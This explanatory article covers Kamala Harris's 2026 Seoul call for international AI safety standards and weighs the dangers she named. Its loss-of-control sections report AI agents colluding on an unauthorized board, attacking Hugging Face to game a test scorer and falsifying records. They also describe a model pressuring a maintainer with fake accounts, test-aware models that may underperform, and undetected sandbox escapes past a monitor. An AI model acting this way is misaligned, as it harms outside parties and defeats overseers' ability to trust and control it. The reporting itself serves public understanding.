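# Kamala Harris's October 2026 call in Seoul for international AI safety standards

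## What Harris said in Seoul

On October 14, 2026, Kamala Harris, vice president of the United States from 2021 to 2025, gave a lecture in Seoul in which she called for international safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI). A safety standard is an agreed statement of what a developer must do or show, such as which tests to run on a new model and what to publish about the results. It may or may not be legally binding. Harris also called for a slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems and binding rules for the American companies that build them, but these two requests got much less attention.

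### The occasion

Harris spoke at the 2026 Asan Memorial Lecture, hosted by the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a South Korean research institute for foreign and security policy. Her speech was titled "American Leadership and the Future of Alliances", and afterwards she held a conversation with Lee Chung-min, an adjunct senior fellow at the institute (Park, 2026, *Harris predicts Democrats will win midterm, slams Trump for weakening Korea alliance*).

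Harris also addressed matters more pressing than AI for a South Korean foreign-policy audience. President Donald Trump had ordered a large cut in joint US-South Korean military exercises in August, according to 凤凰网's *哈里斯现身韩国，批评特朗普削减韩美军演* (2026), a digest of agency reports on a Chinese news portal. Harris criticized that decision, along with Trump's tariffs and his overtures to North Korea.

Harris held no office at the time. She had lost the 2024 presidential election to Trump and was spending the autumn campaigning for Democratic candidates in the November midterms. The Korea Herald's *Kamala Harris says midterms could be 'stopgap' on Trump* (2026) covered her appearance in Detroit, three weeks before Seoul, for Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan. Harris said the Seoul trip was a prior engagement and that she would go straight back to campaigning full time,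 according to 김 (2026) in a Korean financial newspaper article, *방한 해리스 前부통령 "한미동맹은 핵심축"..대선 재출마설 즉답 피해*.

Harris said she was still thinking about running for president again in 2028 and had not decided, according to *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Park quoted a different answer, that 2028 "doesn't matter if we don't win 2026". Harris was a possible candidate and could not commit the United States to anything. Her appeal was still more than a private opinion, because she expected her party to take the House of Representatives and perhaps the Senate, and lasting legal duties for AI companies would need an act of Congress.

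### AI as a test of American leadership

The fullest record of the lecture is the text Harris posted on her Substack newsletter, dated October 15. In *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances*, Harris (2026) described three subjects as both challenges and opportunities: AI, the climate crisis, and economic relationships, in that order. She used all three to support a larger argument about how the United States should behave abroad.

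That argument starts from the order that America and its allies built after the Second World War. Harris thinks it is eroding through economic inequality, disregard for borders and the weakening of shared rules. Military strength was once the main source of power, but "markets and minerals, chips and compute" now count for more ("compute" is the processing power that AI runs on). Governments, including her own, increasingly treat foreign policy as a series of deals with a quick financial return. Harris wants the United States to pursue its short-term interests without giving up its long-term ones. She is impatient both with people who cling to the postwar order and with those who would go back to the world before it.

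AI safety fits this frame well. Like an alliance, a common standard requires sacrifices now and brings benefits slowly, to many parties at once, so a government that looks only for the next deal will tend to skip it. But the frame also complicates what follows, because if chips and compute are now a main source of power, a country that slows its own AI development limits its own strength. Harris comes closest to answering this with her appeal on China, since a rival that also slows down gains no lead.

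### The AI passage

Harris opened the AI passage by writing that, since the arrival of nuclear weapons, the world had not faced an existential risk "on the scale and complexity" of those from AI. She was describing the size of the risk and gave no probability. Her comparison also ranks AI above climate change, the speech's second subject, at least as an existential risk.

Harris's meaning depends heavily on the sense of "existential" here. In the literature on AI risk, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In everyday politics, the word is used more loosely for a threat to the survival or basic working of almost anything, such as a state, an industry or a way of life. In London in 2023, Harris used it more loosely still, for harms to a single person, such as a patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

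The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests the strict sense, but most of the dangers Harris listed next do not. She named bioweapons that could kill millions, cyber-attacks that could paralyze financial, energy and health systems, and loss of control, which she described as agents that "go rogue". An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them.

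Of the three dangers Harris described, only loss of control, in its extreme form, might be an existential risk in the strict sense. A disease that killed millions would be among the worst disasters in history, but humanity recovered from the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions. A bioweapon would have to be far deadlier than the one in her example to qualify. Humanity could also recover from a collapse of banks and power grids. Her list as a whole makes sense only if "existential" has its everyday meaning.

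Harris attributed the list to the AI industry "by the industry's own admission". This helps her argument, because a company that concedes a danger can hardly call a regulator alarmist for repeating it. The admission is weaker as evidence, because although developers know their systems better than anyone, they can also benefit from a reputation for building very powerful machines. Establishing whether the dangers are real requires evidence from tests and incidents.

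After describing the dangers, Harris turned to who should deal with them. She wrote that some people in Washington, whom she did not name, insist that technology companies can police themselves, and answered that a challenge of this magnitude demands "the government's engagement, not abdication". The size of a risk does not by itself show that companies cannot manage it. The usual argument that they cannot is based on incentives. A company that pauses to test its model loses ground to its rivals, while most of any serious damage from an untested model falls on outsiders. Harris did not spell out this argument and turned instead to her record as vice president, which includes voluntary safety commitments she helped secure from leading AI companies. No law obliges a company to make or keep such public promises, so citing them may seem at odds with her criticism of self-policing. She said the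 Biden administration saw them as a starting point, and that the companies' latest round of commitments, which she found much like the first, needs law behind it.

Harris also wrote that she had "called for a slowdown of frontier AI development", referring to a statement she made in September. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Her request therefore does not cover most AI products, and it stops short of a ban or a full halt. The reasoning is that guardrails take time to design and pass, the technology moves faster than legislators do, and the chance to have rules in place before the most dangerous systems arrive is shrinking. Harris asked for the rules to be written faster and the systems to be built more slowly. She did not specify how much slower, for how long, or how the slowdown would be measured.

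Harris's call to slow down marks a change of tone because it implies a tradeoff, at least for a time, between protecting the public and encouraging innovation. As vice president, she had called the choice between them a false one and insisted on doing both, according to the White House's *ICYMI* press release on her London speech.

At home, Harris wanted Washington to require four things of AI companies:

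- robust oversight;
- independent monitoring and testing, which means assessment by people whom the developer does not control;
- transparency and accountability;
- an emergency safety shut-off, a phrase that could mean a technical ability to stop a dangerous system, a legal power to order the stop, or both.

The word "require" is important because it separates this list from everything the companies have promised voluntarily. Harris started with her own country because, she said, the United States is the home of frontier models and so "carries a special responsibility" to make the technology safe.

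Harris wrote that America and its allies must "bring China to the table" so that China helps slow AI development and the talks encourage countries to adopt common standards for testing and transparency. Washington would make its domestic rules mandatory but only encourage other countries to adopt the global standards. Those standards are also narrower than the domestic rules because they leave out oversight and the shut-off. This may reflect realism about what rival governments would sign. The "international AI safety standards", the part of the speech that made the headlines, are therefore the least demanding part of what Harris proposed, while the slowdown is the demanding part of her appeal on China.

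### The Reuters account

Most people who heard about the AI passage in Harris's speech heard about it through Reuters. The Straits Times had the Reuters report on its website by 2:20 p.m. Seoul time, a few hours after her morning speech and before the text appeared on Substack. The report and the text agree on the general direction of her remarks but differ on several details.

| | Published text (Harris) | Reuters report (The Straits Times) |
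|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Bioweapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control | Cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons, systems escaping human control |
| Pace of frontier AI | Slow it down, with China's help | No mention |
| Who must act | Washington, through binding requirements | Governments and technology companies, at once |
| Who belongs "at the table" | China | AI developers |
| Aim with China | A slower pace, and standards for testing and transparency | International rules and standards |

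The two terms for weapons describe different dangers. "AI-enabled weapons" suggests drones or missiles that choose their own targets, which would mean regulating generals and arms makers. With bioweapons, the danger is that an AI model could help somebody design or produce a pathogen. The weapon need not contain any AI, and the remedy lies with the company that trained the model, which can test it for dangerous knowledge and restrict that knowledge. Harris may have used the broader phrase aloud, or the reporter may have condensed "bioweapons" into it. The published list is the better guide to which danger her proposed tests are meant to catch.

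Leaving out the slowdown changes the appeal more. The Reuters version is a call for safeguards and talks with China, and many governments and companies could sign it without changing their plans. In the published version, Harris asks those companies to build their main product more slowly.

Harris told her audience that developers "have to be at the table" if there are to be any guardrails. This is easier to reconcile with the text, where the companies appear as subjects of regulation, because legislators routinely consult an industry before regulating it. But a reader who had only the Reuters quotation could think Harris was proposing a partnership.

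None of the AI quotations in the Reuters report is in the AI passage of Harris's published text. She wrote that the window to act "is closing quickly", whereas Reuters quotes her as saying "My concern is that the window is shutting." She most likely said the quoted words in her conversation with Lee. They sound like answers to a question, and Reuters certainly drew on that part of the event, because its report includes her answer about 2028, and 凤凰网 places the 2028 question in the session after the lecture. But Harris may have improvised during the lecture. A sentence about "blunt, raw transactionalism" that Park took down in Seoul matches the published text almost word for word, so she followed the script in places, but this doesn't show whether she followed it in the AI passage. No press report places the AI quotations in either the lecture or the conversation, and no recording or transcript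 of the event appears to be public.

Reuters quoted Harris as wanting "healthy and robust competition, but not conflict" with China. In the Korean coverage, 김 reported the same line together with her complaints about Chinese dumping and intellectual property theft, and her worries about Taiwan's safety. Harris proposed working with China on AI as an exception to a rivalry she otherwise accepts.

### Reactions

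Little response to the AI passage is documented, and nearly all of it is press coverage. South Korean newspapers treated the lecture as a story about the alliance and American elections. Park led with the midterm forecast and mentioned AI only in a list of long-term American interests. 김 led with the alliance and did not mention AI. 이데일리's headline, *북중러-이란 결속 강화 우려…한미연합훈련 축소 매우 실망* (2026), was about the military exercises and the growing ties among North Korea, China, Russia and Iran.

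In the United States, KFBK News Radio did put the AI appeal in a headline, *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026), on an item it tagged as AI-assisted. According to the item's summary, Harris proposed a federal oversight body and a treaty, but neither is in the AI passage of her text or in the Reuters report that the item closely follows. It also treats Trump's "erratic tariffs" as part of his approach to AI, which looks like a misreading of Reuters. The item is therefore poor evidence that she made either proposal.

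Chinese outlets took more interest. Late on October 14, 环球网, the Chinese-language site of the newspaper Global Times, relayed the Reuters story in *哈里斯警告：遏制AI最严重风险的窗口正在关闭，敦促美国对华开展合作* (2026). An hour later the Beijing Daily (北京日报) republished it as *哈里斯：遏制AI最严重风险的窗口正在关闭，敦促美国对华开展合作* (2026). Both headlines included the call for cooperation with China. Reuters had explained that "they" in the "table" remark were AI developers. 环球网 dropped the explanation and placed the quotation directly after a sentence about American cooperation with China, so a Chinese reader could easily conclude that "they" meant the Chinese.

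Neither Reuters nor 环球网 quoted a reply to the speech from the White House, an AI company or the Chinese government, though one may have come later. The closest thing to an official response is a statement by Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, which 环球网 added at the end of its article. Guo said that China was willing to stay in contact with the United States through channels such as an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He said this on September 28, sixteen days before Harris spoke, so he was stating existing policy rather than answering her. Guo wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, whereas Harris wanted the United States and its allies to set up the talks and China to join them.

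## The three dangers: cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control

Reuters reported that Harris described all three dangers as existential, but in the published text she used the word once, for the risks of AI as a whole. Whether each danger is existential on its own depends on what AI adds to it, and the evidence for that is uneven. In 2026 AI models found flaws that human experts had missed, and AI agents broke into real organizations without permission, so outsiders can study incidents relevant to cyber-attacks and loss of control. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from a laboratory trial and from companies' judgements of their own models.

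### Cyber-attacks

In a cyber-attack, someone enters or interferes with a computer system without the owner's permission. Someone has to find a flaw, and someone then has to use it to get in, avoid notice, reach the machines that matter, and steal or break something. Defenders also have to find flaws, because they can only repair the ones they know about. AI makes scarce expertise easier to get at every stage, but there is much better public evidence that it helps find flaws than that criminals or states use it to carry out attacks.

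The best-documented discovery concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of today's signature schemes, and entered it in a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency. It survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

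Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model read the literature, did the mathematics and ran experiments. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK. One copy considered the decisive idea and dropped it as infeasible, but another made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees.

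Each bit of a key's strength doubles the work of breaking it, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected effort fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect anything, but its designers still withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a blog post for the security company Entrust, called the episode encouraging because the review process exists to catch flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. That is fair for HAWK, but less reassuring for ciphers already in use, many of which Anthropic thinks have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

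The model that succeeded against HAWK also sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, by 200 to 800 times, though that attack is still far from practical. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, in a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength ones.

The model took about a week to find the AES method, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An attacker often has less to check, because running the attack successfully shows that it works. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, make sure the fix breaks nothing else, and get everyone to install it.

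Anthropic has acted as if the danger were real. It kept Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so capable, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. In June, it announced two successors, Fable and Mythos, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and goes to vetted organizations. In the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company conceded that people could use the model's cyber skills to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Even the public version released in September will search source code for flaws, according to its safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Programmers need this capability to secure their own products, but attackers can use it too.

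The Binance theft shows how hard it is to say what AI contributed to a successful attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. Binance's own investigation, described by Futurism the same month, found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal disputed that this was the AI-driven attack on finance that Harris had warned of two weeks before the theft. Segal pointed out that the tool belonged to Binance, and argued that it was the only new element and that every other step could have been done without AI.

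Segal's reading fits the published facts better. The attackers may also have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as writing messages or preparing for the interviews, but the published facts can be explained without that. The case is good evidence that a company gives attackers a new way in when it connects an AI tool to valuable systems, but poor evidence that AI has made thieves more skilled. Testing frontier models for hacking ability would therefore probably not have protected Binance, though tighter limits on what its own tool could do might have.

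Harris warned that cyber-attacks could paralyze financial, energy and health systems. Hackers have already done this on a smaller scale without modern AI. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine, and the grid operators restored it within hours, partly by sending staff to work the switches by hand. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, even though a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for two months.

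To turn outages like these into paralysis, attackers would have to hit many organizations at once, even though they run different software. They would also have to disable backups and manual controls as well as the main systems, and regain access as fast as defenders removed them. AI could help most with attacking many targets and regaining access, which used to require large teams of skilled people. It could help much less where technicians can operate equipment by hand. Long paralysis of a whole sector therefore looks possible but hard, and most plausible where many organizations depend on one supplier or have given up their manual fallbacks.

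A long outage across a continent could kill a great many people, but it would not be existential in the strict sense, because the survivors would still have the knowledge and most of the equipment to rebuild. A cyber-attack could contribute to something worse, for example by giving a nuclear power a false warning of attack, but the existential risk would then come from the nuclear war.

### Weapons

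The "AI-enabled weapons" mentioned in the Reuters report can strike the wrong people and make battles too fast for commanders to follow. Their users are mostly armed forces, which must already follow the laws of war. Harris has claimed credit for getting 30 nations to support principles for military AI, and governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Such weapons could kill on a large scale, but it is hard to see how they could destroy humanity's future unless they drew nuclear powers into war.

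Harris's published text names bioweapons instead. A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin that somebody spreads on purpose. Making one takes knowledge, much of it published, and laboratory skill, which people usually learn by making mistakes under experienced supervision. An AI model could replace some of that supervision by explaining a procedure or working out why it failed. A more capable model might also help specialists design a biological agent that doesn't exist in nature.

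Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities sets separate thresholds for these two kinds of help, and covers chemical weapons as well. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said it was somewhat uncertain.

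The best reason to doubt the danger is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a real laboratory, 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with or without help from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written exam, because a model can answer a question about laboratory work correctly and still be of little use to a beginner doing the work.

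With only 153 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, so its result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. It also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved quickly since. By Anthropic's account, language models went in a single year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had overlooked for years. AI may not improve as quickly in laboratory biology, because cultures have to be kept alive by hand, while a cipher can be attacked entirely on a computer. Still, a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

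The trial and Anthropic's judgement therefore don't contradict each other. They concern models more than a year apart, and perhaps different people, since someone with a basic technical background may get more out of good advice than a novice. Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do, whereas Anthropic estimated what a model might enable and has good reason to err on the side of caution. Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to find out how much of the gap is real.

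A bioweapon would be existential in the strict sense only if it were new, spread easily, killed nearly everyone it infected, and went unnoticed until it had reached almost everywhere. Nobody has shown that such an organism is possible, and remote communities and countermeasures would hinder it. Anthropic's higher threshold is therefore the relevant one for existential risk, while the lower one concerns more familiar disasters.

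In November Anthropic judged that the next version of the model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. But the company sets the threshold as well as judging whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its changes an update to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and a few weeks later the company measured Mythos 5.1 against it. There may have been sound scientific reasons for the update, but an outsider cannot easily tell, which is a fair argument for the independent testing that Harris wants.

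### Loss of control

AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them several times in 2026. Loss of control also requires that those people could not easily stop them, and there is much less evidence of that.

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

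METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned tasks to the rest, and others gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group.

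The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, as part of an attempt to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they were trying to learn how the scoring worked more than to steal answers. They believed the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI had not built in such a check.

The agents' written reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their task, so in that sense they knew it was wrong. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% soon joined in, partly out of an inclination to help their "peers". This near-unanimity is less surprising given that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release. Copies of a model share its bad tendencies, so adding more of them does not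 add dissent.

The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. METR found false entries in at least 96 of them. All were small and obvious tests, and wherever the agents explained themselves, their aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not a human reader. But METR could not rule out subtler tampering. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the attackers had been built on the same model. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could redact the report, although METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

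The incident shows AI agents acting together, on a large scale and outside their permissions, against a company unrelated to their task. People were still able to stop them. Many of the agents' runs had ended by July 12, the day after the attack escalated, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. OpenAI later deactivated the main model. The agents had gained use of a cloud machine rented by another company's customer, but they could only run code on it. The model behind them stayed on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

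Nobody stopped the agents quickly, though. The message board had been running since July 8. METR also relays OpenAI's statement that agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's systems between July 13 and July 19, a period METR did not investigate. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. Whether a delay of days counts as failing to "readily" stop a system depends partly on how the word is defined, but a company that needs days to notice and contain its own agents has limited control over them.

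Other developers and testers had smaller incidents of the same kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the British government, was testing the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July when the model targeted real people outside the test. AISI (2026) reported that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

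Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an innocent mistake is a poor explanation for the attacks. When they recreated the test, the model gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

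Anthropic could more easily excuse four other break-ins by Claude models, because the testers had told those models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. After finding the fourth case, the company searched about 481 million records of model activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that serious break-ins are very rare relative to the amount of work models do. But an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth case, and a search for signs of internet access will not catch misbehaviour that stays within the company's own network.

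Another reason for doubt is that all of these incidents arose in cyber tests, where people had told a model to hack something and had usually removed the filters that would have stopped it. A model that hacks the wrong target during a hacking test has gone too far with a task it was given, which is different from an office assistant turning on its employer. However, the famous incidents are not the only ones. METR documented dozens across all the major AI companies in a risk report earlier in the year, according to The Decoder. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

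For loss of control to become existential in the strict sense, AI systems would have to keep running despite determined efforts to shut them down, gather resources over a long time, and pursue goals that left no room for human choices. METR studied the first of these conditions in February and March 2026, using the best internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the study, reports METR's conclusion that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without permission or oversight, but could not make them robust against an active attempt to shut them down. The study predates the July incident and covered weaker models than those of late 2026. As of October, AI systems still seemed relatively bad at hiding their misbehaviour from people (Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*),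 and the recent incidents had left plenty of evidence.

Nothing observed so far comes close to the worst form of loss of control. The argument that it could happen is an extrapolation from current agents, which already break rules, cooperate and experiment with false records, and are becoming more capable every few months. How far to extrapolate depends a good deal on whether developers can detect the next stage when it comes.

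### Models that suspect a test

Developers look for dangerous behaviour mainly by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. Both methods are getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for AISI on December 2 that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

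A model may work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of the AISI findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. O'Brien wrote in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognizes a test can hide its abilities by underperforming, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. A good result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave with real users.

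The 96% figure covers cases in which the model asked whether it was in a test, which does not necessarily mean that it decided it was or changed its behaviour. Other measurements give lower numbers because they count different things. The earlier Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of the records from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of records for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the same post, cheema complained that Anthropic gave hardly any estimate of the direction or size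 of the effect on the model's behaviour.

That gap is important because suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. The usual worry is that the model behaves better, so tests understate the danger. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while wrongly reasoning that they were simulated, so in that case the suspicion went along with worse behaviour. A model that often believes it is being tested will sometimes believe so when it is not.

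AISI also tested how well models can evade a monitor. It told them to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version without its safeguards, but the model still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

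Reading a model's reasoning would help, provided the model writes it down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. A model that can solve more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

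### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Harris's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is defensible on scale if it refers to the worst plausible outcomes. A new pathogen or an AI system beyond human control could in principle do as much harm as a large nuclear war, or more. But the evidence behind the two fears is very different. The destruction of two cities in August 1945 showed what nuclear weapons could do, while the worst that AI agents have demonstrably done so far is break into companies.

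The comparison works well for shared danger. A pandemic that began with one careless AI company would not stay in that company's country, just as fallout from a nuclear war would drift over neutral states. Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's test even though it had no part in it. Outsiders who bear so much of the risk can reasonably claim a say in how much of it others may take. Rivals also have a common interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, even while they compete in other areas.

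The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well on who controls the technology. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have owned them ever since, and no arms manufacturer has ever been free to decide who gets a warhead. Frontier AI, however, is built by private companies. Anthropic decided by itself to keep Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI decided when to deactivate the model that attacked Hugging Face. A government that wants to control AI must first gain the kind of power over these companies that governments have always had over nuclear weapons.

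AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Each new bomb needs more highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare, expensive and fairly easy to track. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can duplicate at almost no cost. Once a model has been stolen or published, nobody can be sure of recalling every copy, so it is much harder to bring back under control than a stolen warhead. Running many copies of a frontier model still takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are physical and can be counted.

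Civilian use is the hardest difference between AI and nuclear technology to overcome. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but ordinary reactor fuel is enriched to only about 3% to 5%, against around 90% for weapons, and inspectors can measure which one a plant is making. With AI, the same skill often serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. The model that found the flaw in HAWK could help secure other ciphers or break them, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the public and restricted versions as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A rule strict enough to remove the dangerous ability would often remove the useful one too. Inspection is also harder because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem that inspectors measuring uranium enrichment do not face.

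## Voluntary commitments and Harris's record as vice president

In Seoul, Harris supported her proposals with four claims about her time in office. She said that she had gone to Britain in 2023 to call for international AI safety standards, that her administration had rallied 30 nations behind principles for military AI, that her work had helped secure safety promises from AI companies, and that those promises had become the basis of laws in California, New York and Illinois. The first three claims are accurate or nearly so, but the evidence only partly supports the fourth. The military principles and the company promises were voluntary, so their worth depends on what makes governments and companies keep them.

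### How a voluntary commitment works

A government that has no law to make companies behave more safely can ask them for voluntary commitments. Officials and executives agree on a list, the companies sign it publicly, and each company decides for itself what the commitments require. Usually nobody is responsible for checking compliance. A company that breaks its commitments is not fined, though it may lose the trust of customers and staff and may hasten the law it hoped to avoid.

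Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how voluntary commitments can fail. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Its signature may also mislead the public into thinking that something has changed. But voluntary commitments have advantages while a technology is new. Companies can try different methods before anyone knows which works best, and one set of commitments can cover countries with very different legal systems.

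A company that breaks a safety promise can occasionally face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about safety could in principle count as deception. But the agency would have to show that the promise was definite enough to break, and many AI safety promises are too vague for that.

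### The London speech

On November 1, 2023, Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London, the day before she joined British prime minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit. In the speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she called for "a common set of understandings among nations" and said that the United States would apply existing international rules to AI and work with its allies on new ones.

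The only standards she mentioned in that speech were for testing models, to be written by a new American body, the US AI Safety Institute. She did not use the phrase "international standards", but she hoped that American policies would serve as a model for other countries. Her summary in Seoul is therefore a fair paraphrase, though it makes the 2023 speech sound more like the 2026 one than it was. In London she did not mention China or ask anyone to slow down.

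She also defined the dangers differently. She began with cyber-attacks on an unprecedented scale and bioweapons that could endanger millions, which she said people call existential threats because they could end humanity. Then, besides the patient who loses health cover, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people concerned, and whether a flood of false information was not existential for democracy.

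Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover this whole range. The harms to individuals were already happening in 2023, and governments that thought only about catastrophe might have ignored them. But such a broad definition makes standards harder to write, because the harms require very different tests. An inspector has to study an insurance algorithm's decisions about real people to find out whether it is biased, while a model that could help someone make a bioweapon has to be identified by probing it before release.

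By 2026 Harris had narrowed the list. She kept bioweapons and cyber-attacks and added loss of control, which she had not mentioned in London. She dropped the harms to individuals, except for expressing a hope that future guardrails will protect privacy and equal opportunity. She has not explained the change. The incidents of 2026 are one likely reason, since loss of control was mostly a theoretical worry in 2023. The narrower list fits her proposals better, because independent testing and an emergency shut-off suit frontier models much more than they suit an insurer's software.

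Harris announced a package of initiatives in London, including one on armed forces. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presented them as building on an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed two days earlier.

### The declaration on military AI

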